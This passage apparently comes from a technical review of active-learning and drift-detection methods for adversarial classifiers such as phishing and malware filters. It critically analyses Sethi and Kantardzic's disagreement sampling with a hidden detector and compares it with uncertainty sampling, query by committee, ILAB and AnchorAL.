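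In Leong's tests, the language model GPT-4o mini, used as the second classifier, flagged 84% of the 49 attacks and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. If the two models disagreed on the same shares of attacks and harmless prompts, 86% of the samples picked for labeling would be attacks at an attack rate of 5%, and 11% at a rate of 0.1%. The sample of attacks is small, and harmless prompts in a test set may be tidier than real traffic.

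Ordinary traffic also changes, sometimes in ways that affect only one model's features. If b doubled to 5%, the yield in the running example would fall from 66% to 49%, and D would rise by more than two percentage points. At θ = 1.5, that is enough to trigger the alarm even if the attacks don't change. Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments can't measure how often this happens, because their simulated stream always draws its legitimate samples from the same original pool. Leong found that a monitor tracking the distribution of a single classifier's scores raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless the operator recalibrated it on representative samples. A disagreement score may need similar recalibration. Attackers could also deliberately fill the region with samples that waste the oracle's time.

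### The two directions of disagreement

The disagreement region contains samples that the primary model passes but the hidden detector classifies as attacks, and samples that the primary model blocks but the hidden detector accepts. Sethi and Kantardzic put both kinds into one pool and pick from it at random.

Any attacks the primary model missed are among the samples it accepted. If the operator cares mainly about these attacks, labeling blocked samples seems wasteful. Suppose the primary model had accepted all 23 attacks in the running example's region and 6 of the 12 legitimate samples. Picking only from accepted samples would raise the yield from 66% to 23/29, or 79%, and 12 labels would find 9.5 attacks on average instead of 7.9.

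Blocked samples are still worth some labels. Labeling a legitimate page that the primary model blocked helps correct a false positive that affects a real site and its visitors. Confirming drift also depends on precision, which the operator can measure only by labeling blocked samples. Finally, an attack that the primary model blocks but the hidden detector accepts shows a weakness in the hidden detector, which the operator wants to fix before relying on it in the next round.

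The two directions don't necessarily deserve equal shares of the labels. If a filter blocks few pages and its users promptly report wrongly blocked ones, the operator may already have enough labels for blocked pages and can label mostly accepted samples. Users of a filter that silently discards email report fewer of its mistakes, because they may never learn that a message existed. Sethi and Kantardzic don't compare the two directions, so their experiments don't show how to divide the labels.

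### Is it security by obscurity?

One objection is that the method works only while the hidden detector stays hidden. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues list information hiding among the techniques that depend on "security by obscurity" and accept that hiding everything about a classifier would violate the principle.

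They reply that Predict-Detect doesn't hide any features. Attackers may know the full list and can submit any values they like. The operator misrepresents only how important some features are, and attackers can't discover this by probing because the hidden detector never influences the answers they get. In their reply, they also interpret the principle as a warning against relying solely on secrecy, so a secret can still be one part of a defence.

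Attackers can't learn how the hidden detector classifies a sample by querying the primary model, however many queries they send. But Kerckhoffs's principle also covers attackers who know how the system works, and the feature-splitting procedure is public. The same training data always produces the same ranking, so an attacker with a similar dataset could reconstruct much of the division. This is a practical risk because phishing pages and legitimate sites are easy to collect. An operator could reduce it by adding a random element to the division and, as with a cryptographic key, changing that element if it leaks.

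Attackers may not need to know how the features are divided between the two models. In the two-feature example, anyone who has seen the legitimate sample (1, 1) can copy both features without probing. A phisher can download a bank's real login page and imitate everything on it, including features the primary model doesn't use. The hidden detector then helps only if some of its features are hard to imitate without spoiling the attack. A phishing page can copy the bank's layout and wording, but it can't use the bank's domain name and has to send the password somewhere the phisher can read it. Giving the hidden detector at least a few such features would protect it better than secrecy alone, but ranking features by F-value doesn't account for how easily an attacker can change them.

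## The experiment that compared disagreement sampling with random labelling

The yields calculated so far depend on assumed values of a and b, and a higher yield is useful only if it produces a better retrained model. Sethi and Kantardzic measured both the yield and the resulting f-measure in one set of simulations. They used the same kind of alarm and models with each selection rule, and they present the results as initial motivation for the method.

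### The simulated stream

Recorded data are a poor test here because adversarial drift depends on the deployed model. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore wrote a simulator that trains the defender's model and then generates attacks against it.

The simulator keeps four stores of samples: legitimate samples from an existing dataset, attacks from the same dataset, probes that a simulated attacker sends to the model, and new attacks that the attacker builds from successful probes. After probing, the attacker trains an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers on the model's outputs and discards every probe on which the ensemble is less than 80% confident.

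The stream consists of 20,000 random draws from these stores. For the first 1,000 samples, all attacks come from the original dataset. From sample 1,000 to sample 10,000, about 5% of them are probes, too few to set off the alarm. From sample 10,000 onwards, all attacks come from the store of new ones. Legitimate samples come from the same store throughout. At an attack rate of 5%, the stream includes about 1,000 attacks, half of them after sample 10,000.

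The main comparison uses an artificial dataset of 500 samples with ten features. Legitimate samples average 0.75 on every feature and attacks average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both classes. The primary model and the hidden detector are each an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers.

After the alarm, the oracle labels either all 500 stored samples or only 50 or 25 of them. The system divides the features again before retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic ran each selection rule at attack rates of 50%, 10% and 5%.

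### The results

| Attack rate | Labels | f-measure, random labelling | f-measure, disagreement sampling | Yield, random labelling | Yield, disagreement sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52% | 56% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 36% | 61% |
| 10% | 500 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 10% | 43% |
| 10% | 25 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 8% | 48% |
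| 5% | 500 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 4% | 33% |
| 5% | 25 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 4% | 48% |

When 5% of samples were attacks, random labelling found one attack with 25 labels and disagreement sampling found 12. The f-measure was 0.66 for random labelling and 0.84 for disagreement sampling. The improvement was slightly larger when 10% were attacks, from 0.65 to 0.86. With 50 labels, the improvement fell to 0.14 at 10% attacks and 0.10 at 5%. When half of the samples were attacks, neither rule was clearly better.

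At both low attack rates, disagreement sampling scored higher with 25 labels than random labelling did with 50. Its f-measure with 25 labels was also within 0.10 of what either rule achieved when the oracle labelled the entire pool, which is 20 times as many samples.

The difference in yield is far too large to be due to chance. If 5% of samples are attacks, 25 randomly chosen samples would include 12 or more attacks less than once in a billion rounds.

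The reason the f-measure improved is less clear. Disagreement sampling gives the models more attacks to learn from, but it also selects attacks that fool only one of the two models. The number of attacks may be the main reason. In the balanced stream, random labelling found nine attacks with 25 labels and reached an f-measure of 0.89, about the same as disagreement sampling. But f-measures at different attack rates aren't strictly comparable. A better test, which Sethi and Kantardzic did not include, would be to retrain on 12 randomly chosen attacks and 13 legitimate samples in a stream where attacks are rare, and check whether the f-measure is still lower than with disagreement sampling.

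### What an f-measure of 0.66 means in this stream

The f-measures cover the whole stream, including the first 10,000 samples, when the original model still works. Suppose a model catches every attack in the first half, misses every attack in the second half and never blocks a legitimate sample. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so

f = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

This calculation assumes that Sethi and Kantardzic counted decisions over all 20,000 samples together, and it gives the same value at any attack rate. The assumed pattern of errors matches another of their results. In a balanced stream from the same dataset, a model that was never retrained had an accuracy of 74.2%, close to the 75% it would have had if its only errors were missing every attack in the second half.

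After retraining on 25 randomly chosen, labelled samples, the classifier scored 0.65 and 0.66 at the two low attack rates. This retraining seems to have achieved almost nothing.

One likely reason is that the system retrains only on the new labels, which include just one or two attacks, so a model that accepts everything still fits them well. If both retrained models accept everything, they never disagree, so D stays at zero and the alarm can't go off. One unlucky draw could therefore leave the system unprotected for the rest of the stream. Sethi and Kantardzic don't mention reweighting the rare class or keeping any of the old training data. Either might have helped random labelling, particularly on a dataset this simple, so part of the gap may come from how they retrained the models.

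Even a perfect repair would score only about 0.98, because attacks keep getting through while the disagreement score rises and the pool fills, which takes roughly 6% of the second half of the stream. A perfect repair would therefore score only about 0.3 higher than no repair, and the gain from 0.66 to 0.84 is more than half of that difference.

An f-measure of 0.84 still leaves many errors. At an attack rate of 5%, it could mean that the retrained model caught every later attack but wrongly blocked about 380 legitimate samples, or that it blocked no legitimate samples but caught only 45% of the later attacks. These cases would need different fixes, and the f-measure alone doesn't show which one occurred.

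### Noise between runs

When the oracle labels all 500 samples, there is nothing to select, so the two rules should give the same result apart from chance. But their f-measures differ by 0.01 at attack rates of 50% and 10%, and by 0.05 at 5%. The yields also differ. At an attack rate of 10%, the pool contained 57 attacks in the random-labelling run and 45 in the disagreement-sampling run, so the two rules were not choosing from the same pool.

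Chance probably matters even more when the oracle labels only 25 samples, because the retrained model depends heavily on which 25 they are. Chance probably affected at least one result in the table. With 50 random labels, the f-measure was higher at an attack rate of 5%, where the labels included two attacks, than at 10%, where they included five.

The number of runs behind each figure is unclear. Sethi and Kantardzic say they averaged their earlier experiments, on balanced streams, over ten runs, but they don't say so for this one. All nine yields for random labelling correspond to whole numbers of attacks (36% of 25 is nine, for instance, and 11.4% of 500 is 57), which would be unlikely if they were averages over ten runs. Three of the yields for disagreement sampling don't correspond to whole numbers, so those settings may combine several runs or use a slightly different number of labels.

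With limited labels and rare attacks, all four comparisons favour disagreement sampling, by 0.10 to 0.21. These gains are two to four times the largest difference under full labelling, so a real improvement is likely on this dataset, but its size is uncertain. Repeating each setting 30 times, with both rules run on the same streams, would have settled whether the improvement is real and how large it is. This would have been easy because the whole experiment runs on simulated data. The differences in the balanced stream, 0.03 in one direction and 0.02 in the other, are small enough to be noise.

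### An easy dataset

Disagreement sampling can use only about half of its labels, 12 of 25, inside the disagreement region. At both low attack rates, it found 12 attacks in total. The 13 labels outside the region would find less than one attack on average, so nearly every sample picked inside it must have been an attack. This means that b, the share of legitimate samples on which the models disagree, was close to zero.

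The dataset makes this result almost inevitable, because the averages of the two classes are ten standard deviations apart on every feature. A model that used just one feature, with a threshold halfway between the averages, would wrongly block about one legitimate sample in 3.5 million. Two such models would almost never disagree about a legitimate sample, so almost any sample they disagree on is an attack, however rare attacks are.

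Disagreement sampling would find fewer attacks in real data. Judging by the accuracy figures in the previous section, the models for phishing pages might disagree on about 15% of legitimate samples. With that value and an attack rate of 5%, 25 labels chosen by disagreement would find about two attacks on average. That is more than the 1.25 expected from random labelling, but far fewer than 12.

The results also look lucky for another reason. In the test on withheld features by Sethi and colleagues, 67% of the attacks on this artificial dataset also passed the hidden model. If the same had happened here, a pool with 25 attacks would have had only about eight in the disagreement region, too few to supply 12.

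The random division of features in that test can't explain much of the difference, because all ten features in this dataset are equally informative. Chance is a more plausible explanation. The pool may have contained more than 25 attacks, or this attacker's probes may have revealed less than usual about the hidden half.

### The check on four datasets

Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the comparison on four datasets at an attack rate of 10%, with 50 labels from a pool of 500.

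| Dataset | Samples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 500 | 10 |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 1,886 | 26 |
| Phishing pages | 11,055 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 1,499 | 16 |

They show the results in a chart and report that disagreement sampling had the higher f-measure and found a larger share of attacks on all four datasets. If the two rules were equally good, one of them would come out ahead on all four by luck about one time in eight. The check is therefore modest evidence that the advantage extends beyond the artificial data, and it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

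Disagreement sampling could plausibly help with phishing pages even if the models often disagree about legitimate ones. If 10% of pages are attacks, the same rough estimates as before suggest that labelling 50 pages this way would yield eight or nine attacks for retraining, compared with five from random labelling.

Only two of the four datasets come from security applications. In the digits dataset, 0 stands in for legitimate samples and 8 for attacks. The check was also milder than the most striking row of the main table, with twice as many labels and twice the attack rate. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test the combination of 25 labels and 5% attacks on real data, and they tested no attack rate below 5%. The experiment therefore covers rates like those in email traffic but not those in card payments, which are hundreds of times lower.

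### Limits of the simulation

The simulated attacker learns only from the primary model's answers and doesn't know that a hidden detector exists. This is the most favourable case for disagreement sampling.

The attacks are only lists of feature values. For the phishing data, an average of successful probes may not match any web page that could be built, let alone one that still collects passwords. Real attackers can only make changes that keep their attacks working.

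The simulator draws legitimate samples from the same data used to train the models, and models tend to make fewer mistakes on samples they have already seen. This keeps b low and the yield high. The artificial dataset has only 500 samples, but at an attack rate of 5% the stream includes about 19,000 legitimate samples, so each legitimate one appears at least 38 times on average.

The oracle labels every sample correctly as soon as the pool is full, because the simulator keeps track of which store each sample came from. A human analyst takes time and sometimes makes mistakes. Mistakes could be especially harmful here, since samples on which two models disagree may also be hard for people to label.

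The stream has only one wave of attacks. After the system retrains its models, the attacker keeps sending samples from the same store and doesn't probe the new primary model. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who return five times, but in balanced streams where the oracle labelled the entire pool after every alarm. It is therefore unknown whether models retrained on 25 labels would select samples equally well in the next round. The attacker would be partly familiar with their redivided features, and the hidden detector would have learned from very little data.

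The experiment compares disagreement sampling only with random labelling. Its results support using information from the two models when attacks are rare, but an operator could use that information in other ways, such as labelling the samples that the hidden detector most confidently classifies as attacks. Established active-learning rules, such as uncertainty sampling, might also have beaten random labelling in the same stream.

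### Replications and later work

Nobody seems to have published a replication of this comparison, although checking every work that cites Sethi and Kantardzic might reveal one. Later studies use related ideas or test other parts of their work.

The method closest in purpose is from *An Unsupervised Drift Detector for Online Imbalanced Evolving Streams* (Himaja, Padmaja and Krishna, 2019), which deals with streams that have a rare class. It also looks for drift without labels first and then confirms it with labels. The first stage compares each feature's distribution in a new batch with its distribution in the training data. If the second stage confirms the drift, the oracle labels the samples the model is uncertain about, along with some random ones, and a new model replaces the old one.

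Himaja and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams of 1,000 samples with two features, in which the rare class made up as little as 10%. When the class proportions stayed constant, their detector found every drift, while three established detectors often missed drifts at the 10% rate. But it needed far more labels than Sethi and Kantardzic's system. At the 10% rate, the oracle labelled between 21% and 38% of the stream, depending on the data and the type of classifier, whereas a single round of 25 labels is about 0.1% of Sethi and Kantardzic's stream. Attackers did not cause the drifts in these tests. Himaja and colleagues counted detected drifts but did not compare their selection rule with random labelling alone, so their results don't show how much the choice of samples contributed.

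*Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes CDSeer, a drift detector that also relies on a second model. This "inspector" model serves a different purpose from the hidden detector. It estimates the labels of samples that no person has checked, and CDSeer uses the estimates to detect drift. People still label some samples, but the number and timing of requests are predictable, so an organisation can plan the work.

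Before Predict-Detect, Sethi and Kantardzic developed an alarm that tracks how many samples fall where a classifier is uncertain. Two bachelor's theses examine this approach. *Detecting Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models* (André, 2023) studies how well alarms of this type identify drift in artificial and real data, and Barabasev (2024) applies the earlier alarm to the BODMAS malware dataset. Neither tests disagreement sampling. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* is closer to security, and its experiments include streams with few labels, but they measure how well a different detector withstands poisoned data.

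## How disagreement differs from uncertainty and from searching for attacks

Sethi and Kantardzic compared disagreement sampling only with random labelling. Several older rules also use current models to choose samples, and three of them are similar enough to be confused with disagreement sampling. They can pick quite different samples, and attackers can evade some of them more easily than others.

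### Four rules applied to seven pages

Suppose a phishing filter scores each page's address, wording and hosting from 0 (typical of past phishing) to 1 (typical of legitimate pages). In the training data, legitimate pages score around 0.8 on all three features and phishing pages around 0.2, so any one feature is enough to separate them. The primary model ignores hosting and accepts a page if the average of its address and wording scores is above 0.5.

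The operator could choose pages to label in four ways:

- Uncertainty sampling labels the pages whose average is closest to 0.5.
- Query by committee trains several models for the same task and labels the pages on which their votes are split. Here, three models give the address a weight of 80%, 50% or 20%, and the wording the rest.
- Co-testing trains two models on separate sets of features and labels pages on which they conflict. Here, one model uses only the address and the other only the wording.
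- Disagreement sampling labels pages on which the primary model and a hidden detector differ. Here, the hidden detector uses only the hosting.

| Page | True class | Address | Wording | Hosting | Primary model's average | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity with a home-made site | legitimate | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.52 | uncertainty sampling |
| Bank page in a rare language | legitimate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | committee, co-testing |
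| Careless new attack | attack | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.70 | co-testing, hidden detector |
| Careful new attack | attack | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | hidden detector |
| Shop on a cheap host | legitimate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | hidden detector |
| Attack on a hijacked legitimate site | attack | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | none |
| Old attack | attack | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | none |

The primary model is least certain about the charity's page, but all three committee members narrowly accept it. They disagree on the bank page because its address and wording suggest different labels, and the members weigh the two differently. The careful attacker has made both the address and the wording look legitimate, so every model trained on those features accepts the page, and only the hosting reveals the attack. The hidden detector also wrongly flags a shop, which uses up a label. Every model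 accepts the hijacked site, so only a lucky random draw or a deliberate search would find it.

Co-testing would pick the same pages as the hidden detector if its two models were the primary model and the hosting model. But co-testing doesn't require the operator to keep either model secret. If both models influence which pages the filter blocks, attackers can probe the filter and learn that hosting matters, and some will move to better hosts.

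### What the guarantees assume

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced query by committee in *Query by Committee* (1992). In their simplest example, the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether a chosen point lies above or below it. The labels so far confine the number to an interval. Each committee member guesses a position at random within that interval, so any point on which the members disagree also lies inside it. If every label halves the interval, ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length. Ten randomly chosen points would leave an interval of length 1/6 on average, because most later points fall where the label is already known.

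Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for a simple linear classifier. The error fell exponentially with the number of labels under committee selection, but only in inverse proportion to it under random selection. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) extended the analysis to a more general class of problems. It assumes that a sample's features determine its class without noise, that the learner knows beforehand how probable each rule is, and that samples come independently from one fixed distribution. The committee members must also be picked at random from the rules that fit the labels so far, which ordinary training achieves only roughly.

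A low attack rate doesn't violate these assumptions, but it can make the guarantee useless. The guarantee limits ε, the share of all samples that the final model gets wrong. When 0.1% of samples are attacks, a model that accepts everything already has an error of only 0.1%. To be sure of catching nine attacks in ten, the operator would have to set ε to 0.01%. With two committee members, the algorithm stops once they have agreed on more than

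t = (1/ε) · ln(3.29 · (n + 1)² / δ)

samples in a row, where n is the number of labels so far and δ is the accepted chance of failure. After 50 labels, with δ at 5%, t is about 120,000. The number of labels grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/ε. In theory, then, rare attacks mainly require more unlabelled traffic, which operators usually have. But a pool of 500 samples is far too small for this guarantee.

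Attackers violate the assumptions. They change their samples after the model is deployed, so its low error on earlier traffic is no longer a good guide to its error on new traffic. If an attacker exactly copies the features of a legitimate sample, the features also no longer determine the class.

Co-testing has a simpler guarantee that each label will be useful. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, in *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), assume that each set of features is enough to learn the correct classes. If the two models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the label is certain to give that model useful information. Co-testing retrains both models and looks for new disagreements after every label, whereas Sethi and Kantardzic select a whole batch at once.

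This guarantee holds at any attack rate, but the label may not reveal an attack. When attacks are very rare, the models may disagree mostly on legitimate samples that one of them wrongly flags. Labeling these would reduce false alarms but wouldn't help the operator catch more attacks.

An adversary undermines the assumption that each feature set is enough to classify a page. The careful attack in the table has an address and wording that could belong to a legitimate page. Its label shows that the primary model was wrong, but retraining on the same two features can't fix the mistake without also blocking legitimate pages. The operator has to move some hosting information into the primary model, which risks exposing that information to probing.

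Neither guarantee helps directly with samples that both models get wrong. *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2010) covers cases where even the best model for each feature set makes mistakes. It assumes there are enough conflicts relative to the samples on which both models agree but are wrong. In the earlier test on withheld features, about half of the phishing attacks got past both models, so there were about as many conflicts as shared mistakes. If attackers could imitate every feature, there would be no attacks among the conflicts. The models might still disagree on many legitimate samples, but labelling those would provide no information about the missed attacks.

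### Why uncertainty misses a confident evasion

Uncertainty sampling works well when the main problem is an imprecise boundary. Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced the method in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* and used it to sort news stories. They reported that it cut the number of texts people had to label by a factor of up to 500 for the same level of performance. However, news stories don't change in response to the classifier.

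The simulated attackers described earlier discard any probes that seem to have passed the primary model narrowly, so the attacks they build from the remaining probes lie well inside the accepted region. An operator who labels the samples closest to the boundary will mostly be labeling unusual legitimate pages and clumsy attacks.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this with MD3 (margin density drift detection), their earlier alarm. It is based on how many samples fall in a classifier's margin, the region where its predictions are uncertain. Here the classifier was an ensemble of 50 linear models, each using a random half of the features, and the margin was the region where the models disagreed strongly. MD3 therefore works much like a committee, but all its models use features that attackers can probe.

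The comparison of MD3 with Predict-Detect used balanced streams of 20,000 samples with a single wave of attacks. The accuracy figures are averages over ten runs. Predict-Detect divides the features again when it retrains.

| Dataset | Never retrained | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every sample labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
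| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 missed the drift on all four datasets, so it never retrained and did no better than a model that was never updated. Predict-Detect detected the drift every time and used 500 labels, 2.5% of the stream. This raised accuracy on phishing pages from 68.5% to 91.3%.

The gap was also large when the attackers returned five times. MD3 raised no alarms on the artificial data or the mouse movements, and two on each of the other datasets. Its accuracy on phishing pages was 62.4%, compared with 94.7% for Predict-Detect.

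The simulated attacker was unusually well suited to defeating MD3. It also used 50 linear models, each with a random half of the features, to filter out narrow passes, so it removed almost exactly the samples MD3 was designed to count. An attacker with a cruder filter would probably leave more attacks in the margin. Sethi and Kantardzic had previously found that MD3 performed about as well as an alarm with access to every label in ordinary drift, where nobody is trying to hide.

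The comparison also concerns alarms rather than the choice of samples, since the oracle labelled the whole pool after each alarm. It is therefore only indirect evidence against uncertainty sampling. The test by Sethi and colleagues described earlier is more direct. In it, at most 22% of a careful attacker's successful samples fell where an ensemble was nearly evenly split, so uncertainty sampling could find some of these attacks but would miss most of them.

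### When the starting model has seen too few attacks

Uncertainty sampling can also fail without an adversary. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with objectionable content, such as hate speech. For some categories, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million is objectionable.

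Kongmanee and colleagues warned that a rule that selects only uncertain samples may never reach groups that the model has missed. It keeps selecting samples near the model's current boundary, where most pages are ordinary. The new labels shift that boundary slightly but leave the model just as confident about the missed groups, so the rule passes over them again in the next round.

Attenberg and Provost saw this happen on a collection of newsgroup messages with about 80 ordinary messages for every one on science. Uncertainty sampling improved the model quickly at first and then stalled. They tracked the model's ranking of each science message and found whole groups that it confidently classed as ordinary and whose ranking hardly changed from round to round. The model improved again only after uncertainty sampling had used up the less certain messages. A version of query by committee that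 favoured the rare class had the same problem, because all of its members classed the missed groups as ordinary.

In their alternative, guided learning, people search for examples of each class, for instance with a search engine. A person who knows what hate speech looks like can think of search terms for kinds that are missing from the model's training data. Attenberg and Provost simulated this with already labeled data, drawing half of each batch at random from the rare class and half from the ordinary class. On six text datasets with 20 to 200 ordinary examples for each rare one, guided learning generally improved the model much faster than either active-learning rule.

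They also varied the imbalance on one dataset from 5 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, neither random labelling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single rare example in 10,000 labels. The earlier formula predicts this for random labelling, since 10,000 draws would contain one rare example on average and none 37% of the time. Uncertainty sampling did no better because the model had no information to guide its choices.

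Whether searching is worthwhile depends on its cost. On the newsgroup messages, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave about the same improvement for the money when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, Attenberg and Provost found that paid online workers could supply several hundred objectionable pages, each at about twice the cost of labelling one.

When finding an example by searching cost eight times as much as labeling one, combining the methods worked best. The hybrid began with guided learning and switched to uncertainty sampling when further searching was no longer worth the cost. It switched after spending the price of about 2,000 labels, or roughly 250 searched examples. By then the model had seen enough kinds of rare example for uncertainty sampling to be useful. The model then improved sharply and reached an AUC in the high 0.90s at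 a much lower cost than either method needed alone.

The simulation probably overstates how well searching works, because it draws rare examples evenly from the whole class, whereas a person finds the ones that come to mind or rank highly in a search engine. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this and warn that unusual groups of examples may be hard to find. Phishing pages are harder still to search for, because many disappear before a search engine could index them. An analyst would have to search user reports, blocklists or the filter's own records instead, and user reports and blocklists are likely to under-represent attacks that evade detection.

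### Families that selection overlooks

Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach designed *ILAB* to find missing groups without asking anyone to search for them. They begin with an example in which five families lie along a line. Two harmless families make up 85% of the data, and two malicious ones, with 4% and 10%, lie beyond them. A third malicious family, with 1%, lies on the harmless side. The starting labels probably include none of this small family, so the model places its boundary between the large groups. Uncertainty sampling then refines that boundary and never selects examples from the small family for labeling, so the finished detector will miss that family.

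In ILAB, the expert gives each sample a family as well as a class. Each round in the experiments had 100 labels, with ten for the samples closest to the boundary and 90 spread over the known families. ILAB estimates what a typical member of each family looks like, then uses half of that family's labels on the most typical samples and half on the least typical, which may belong to a new family. It does this both for samples the model classifies as harmless and for those it classifies as malicious, since either group could contain a missed family.

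Beaugnon and colleagues tested ILAB on 10,000 PDF files and 74,826 network connections, with 10% of each malicious. Every run began with 7 malicious and 13 harmless samples from the largest families. They allowed 1,000 labels for the files and 2,000 for the connections, and averaged the results over 15 runs.

ILAB found almost all of the 46 families in the files and the 34 in the connections, while uncertainty sampling missed many. ILAB's final models were also better at ranking malicious samples above harmless ones. Uncertainty sampling was ahead early on for the network connections because it used all its labels to refine the boundary. Aladin, an older family-based method, found slightly more families than ILAB but took much longer to choose the samples.

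These results may overstate how well ILAB would find real attack families. Neither the PDF files nor the harmless connections came with family labels, so the researchers created families by grouping similar samples automatically. This gives an advantage to a method that searches for groups of similar samples. The malicious connections had real family labels, so that part of the test is more convincing. The comparison didn't include random labelling.

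Beaugnon and colleagues also used ILAB on a day's traffic between a protected network and 463,913 outside addresses. They started with 70 obvious scans (attempts to find open entry points) and 70 normal examples. With 1,000 labels, the expert found several stealthier kinds of scan, as well as attempts to overload the network. The project shows that ILAB can find new kinds of attack, but it doesn't show how many ILAB misses, because nobody knew how many kinds the traffic contained.

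ILAB is meant to build a first training set before the detector goes into service, and Beaugnon and colleagues assume that no adversary is trying to mislead the selection. ILAB also needs more labels than a small maintenance round provides. With 46 known families, 90 labels allow about two per family. With 25 labels split in the same proportions, about half of the families would get none.

### Looking near known attacks

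*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) uses known rare examples as starting points. In each round, it picks ten labelled texts from each class, all different from one another, as anchors. For each anchor, it retrieves the 50 most similar unlabelled texts, using numerical representations from a language model. With two classes, this gives a smaller pool of at most 1,000 texts, to which the operator can apply uncertainty sampling or any other rule. The anchors change every round, so the search moves to different parts of the data.

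Lesci and Vlachos tested this on four text-classification tasks whose rare classes made up about 0.1% to 1% of the data. They started with five examples of each rare class and labelled 25 texts per round, up to a total of 5,000. They limited each run to six hours. One comparison method searched a random part of the pool. Another, SEALS, searched near every labelled text and so had to process more candidates each round.

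The rarest class in the two-class tasks was agricultural products, at 0.09% of an Amazon catalogue. With uncertainty sampling inside each smaller pool, selecting samples took a total of 4.4 minutes for AnchorAL, 29 minutes for the random pools and 85 minutes for SEALS. With the same number of labels, the f-measure for the rare class, averaged over the rounds, was roughly 0.54 for AnchorAL, 0.53 for SEALS and 0.45 for the random pools. Looking near known examples helped, but AnchorAL's main advantage over SEALS was speed. On a task with business news as the rare class, SEALS was slightly better.

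The anchors matter most when the pool is small. When Lesci and Vlachos replaced the anchored pool with a similarly small random one, the score for agricultural products fell by more than half. A random selection of 1,000 texts would contain an average of 0.9 texts about these products, so in many rounds the pool had none for uncertainty sampling to select.

AnchorAL needs rare examples to start from. After an attack changes, the operator may have only old attacks as anchors, and their neighbours will mostly resemble old attacks. Once the oracle has confirmed one careful new attack, its neighbours are a good place to look for more of the same campaign. But these additional examples could be too similar to be useful, a problem Fairstein and colleagues suspected in their own experiment.

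Lesci and Vlachos are less optimistic than Attenberg and Provost about asking people to search. They argue that searching takes significantly more time in practice and depends on whether annotators can think of useful keywords. The two positions are compatible if people search for a few examples to use as the first anchors and the system then finds similar ones automatically.

### Matching the rule to what the operator doesn't know

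Before labelling any samples, an operator can get some idea of which problem they have. If the boundary is imprecise, more samples tend to fall close to it, so the margin density that MD3 tracks should rise. In that case, uncertainty sampling and query by committee are sensible choices, provided the models already recognise the main kinds of attack.

Attacks that the classifier confidently labels benign barely change the margin density but raise disagreement with the hidden detector, as happened in Sethi and Kantardzic's streams. Labels should then go to the samples on which the classifier and the detector disagree. Adding committee members wouldn't help if they all used features the attacker had already learned to imitate.

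An attack family that both the primary model and the hidden detector accept may not affect disagreement or uncertainty. The operator may first learn of it from a victim's complaint or another company's report. Without a known example, the operator has to rely on labeling random samples, searching deliberately, or using a method like ILAB that looks for unusual groups. Once the operator has one example, AnchorAL's approach can help find others.

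These problems can occur together, so a system might split its labels. With a budget of 25, the operator could first label 12 samples from the disagreement region, then use some of the remaining 13 on the nearest neighbours of any attacks found and the rest on random samples. The random samples would give some chance of finding an attack family that every model accepts. This combination is plausible but untested, since none of these studies compared the rules on a stream with rare attacks and an attacker who adapts to the deployed model.

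## Chosen labels against random labels in malware detection

Malware researchers have large collections of real files with known dates. They can replay several years of files in order, test a detector on each month's files as if they were new, and allow a fixed number of labels before retraining it. These replays provide the real samples and real change over time that Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation lacked. They still don't include an attacker who reacts to the detector, because the researchers trained their detectors on stored files and the malware's writers never had a chance to probe those detectors.

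The oracle in these replays is usually a vote among antivirus products. In *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, a file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as legitimate if no product flags it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. Files that one to four products flag meet neither condition, so the test excludes the most disputed cases.

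### Eight rules on Windows and Android files

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares eight selection rules, including random labelling, on two datasets. EMBER contains 1.5 million Windows program files, about half of them malicious. Its detector starts with one fully labelled month, and each later month is used first to test the detector and then as the pool of samples to label. ELSA contains Android apps, with nine legitimate apps for every malicious one. Its detector starts with 75,000 labelled apps, and another 137,500 arrive in ten quarterly batches.

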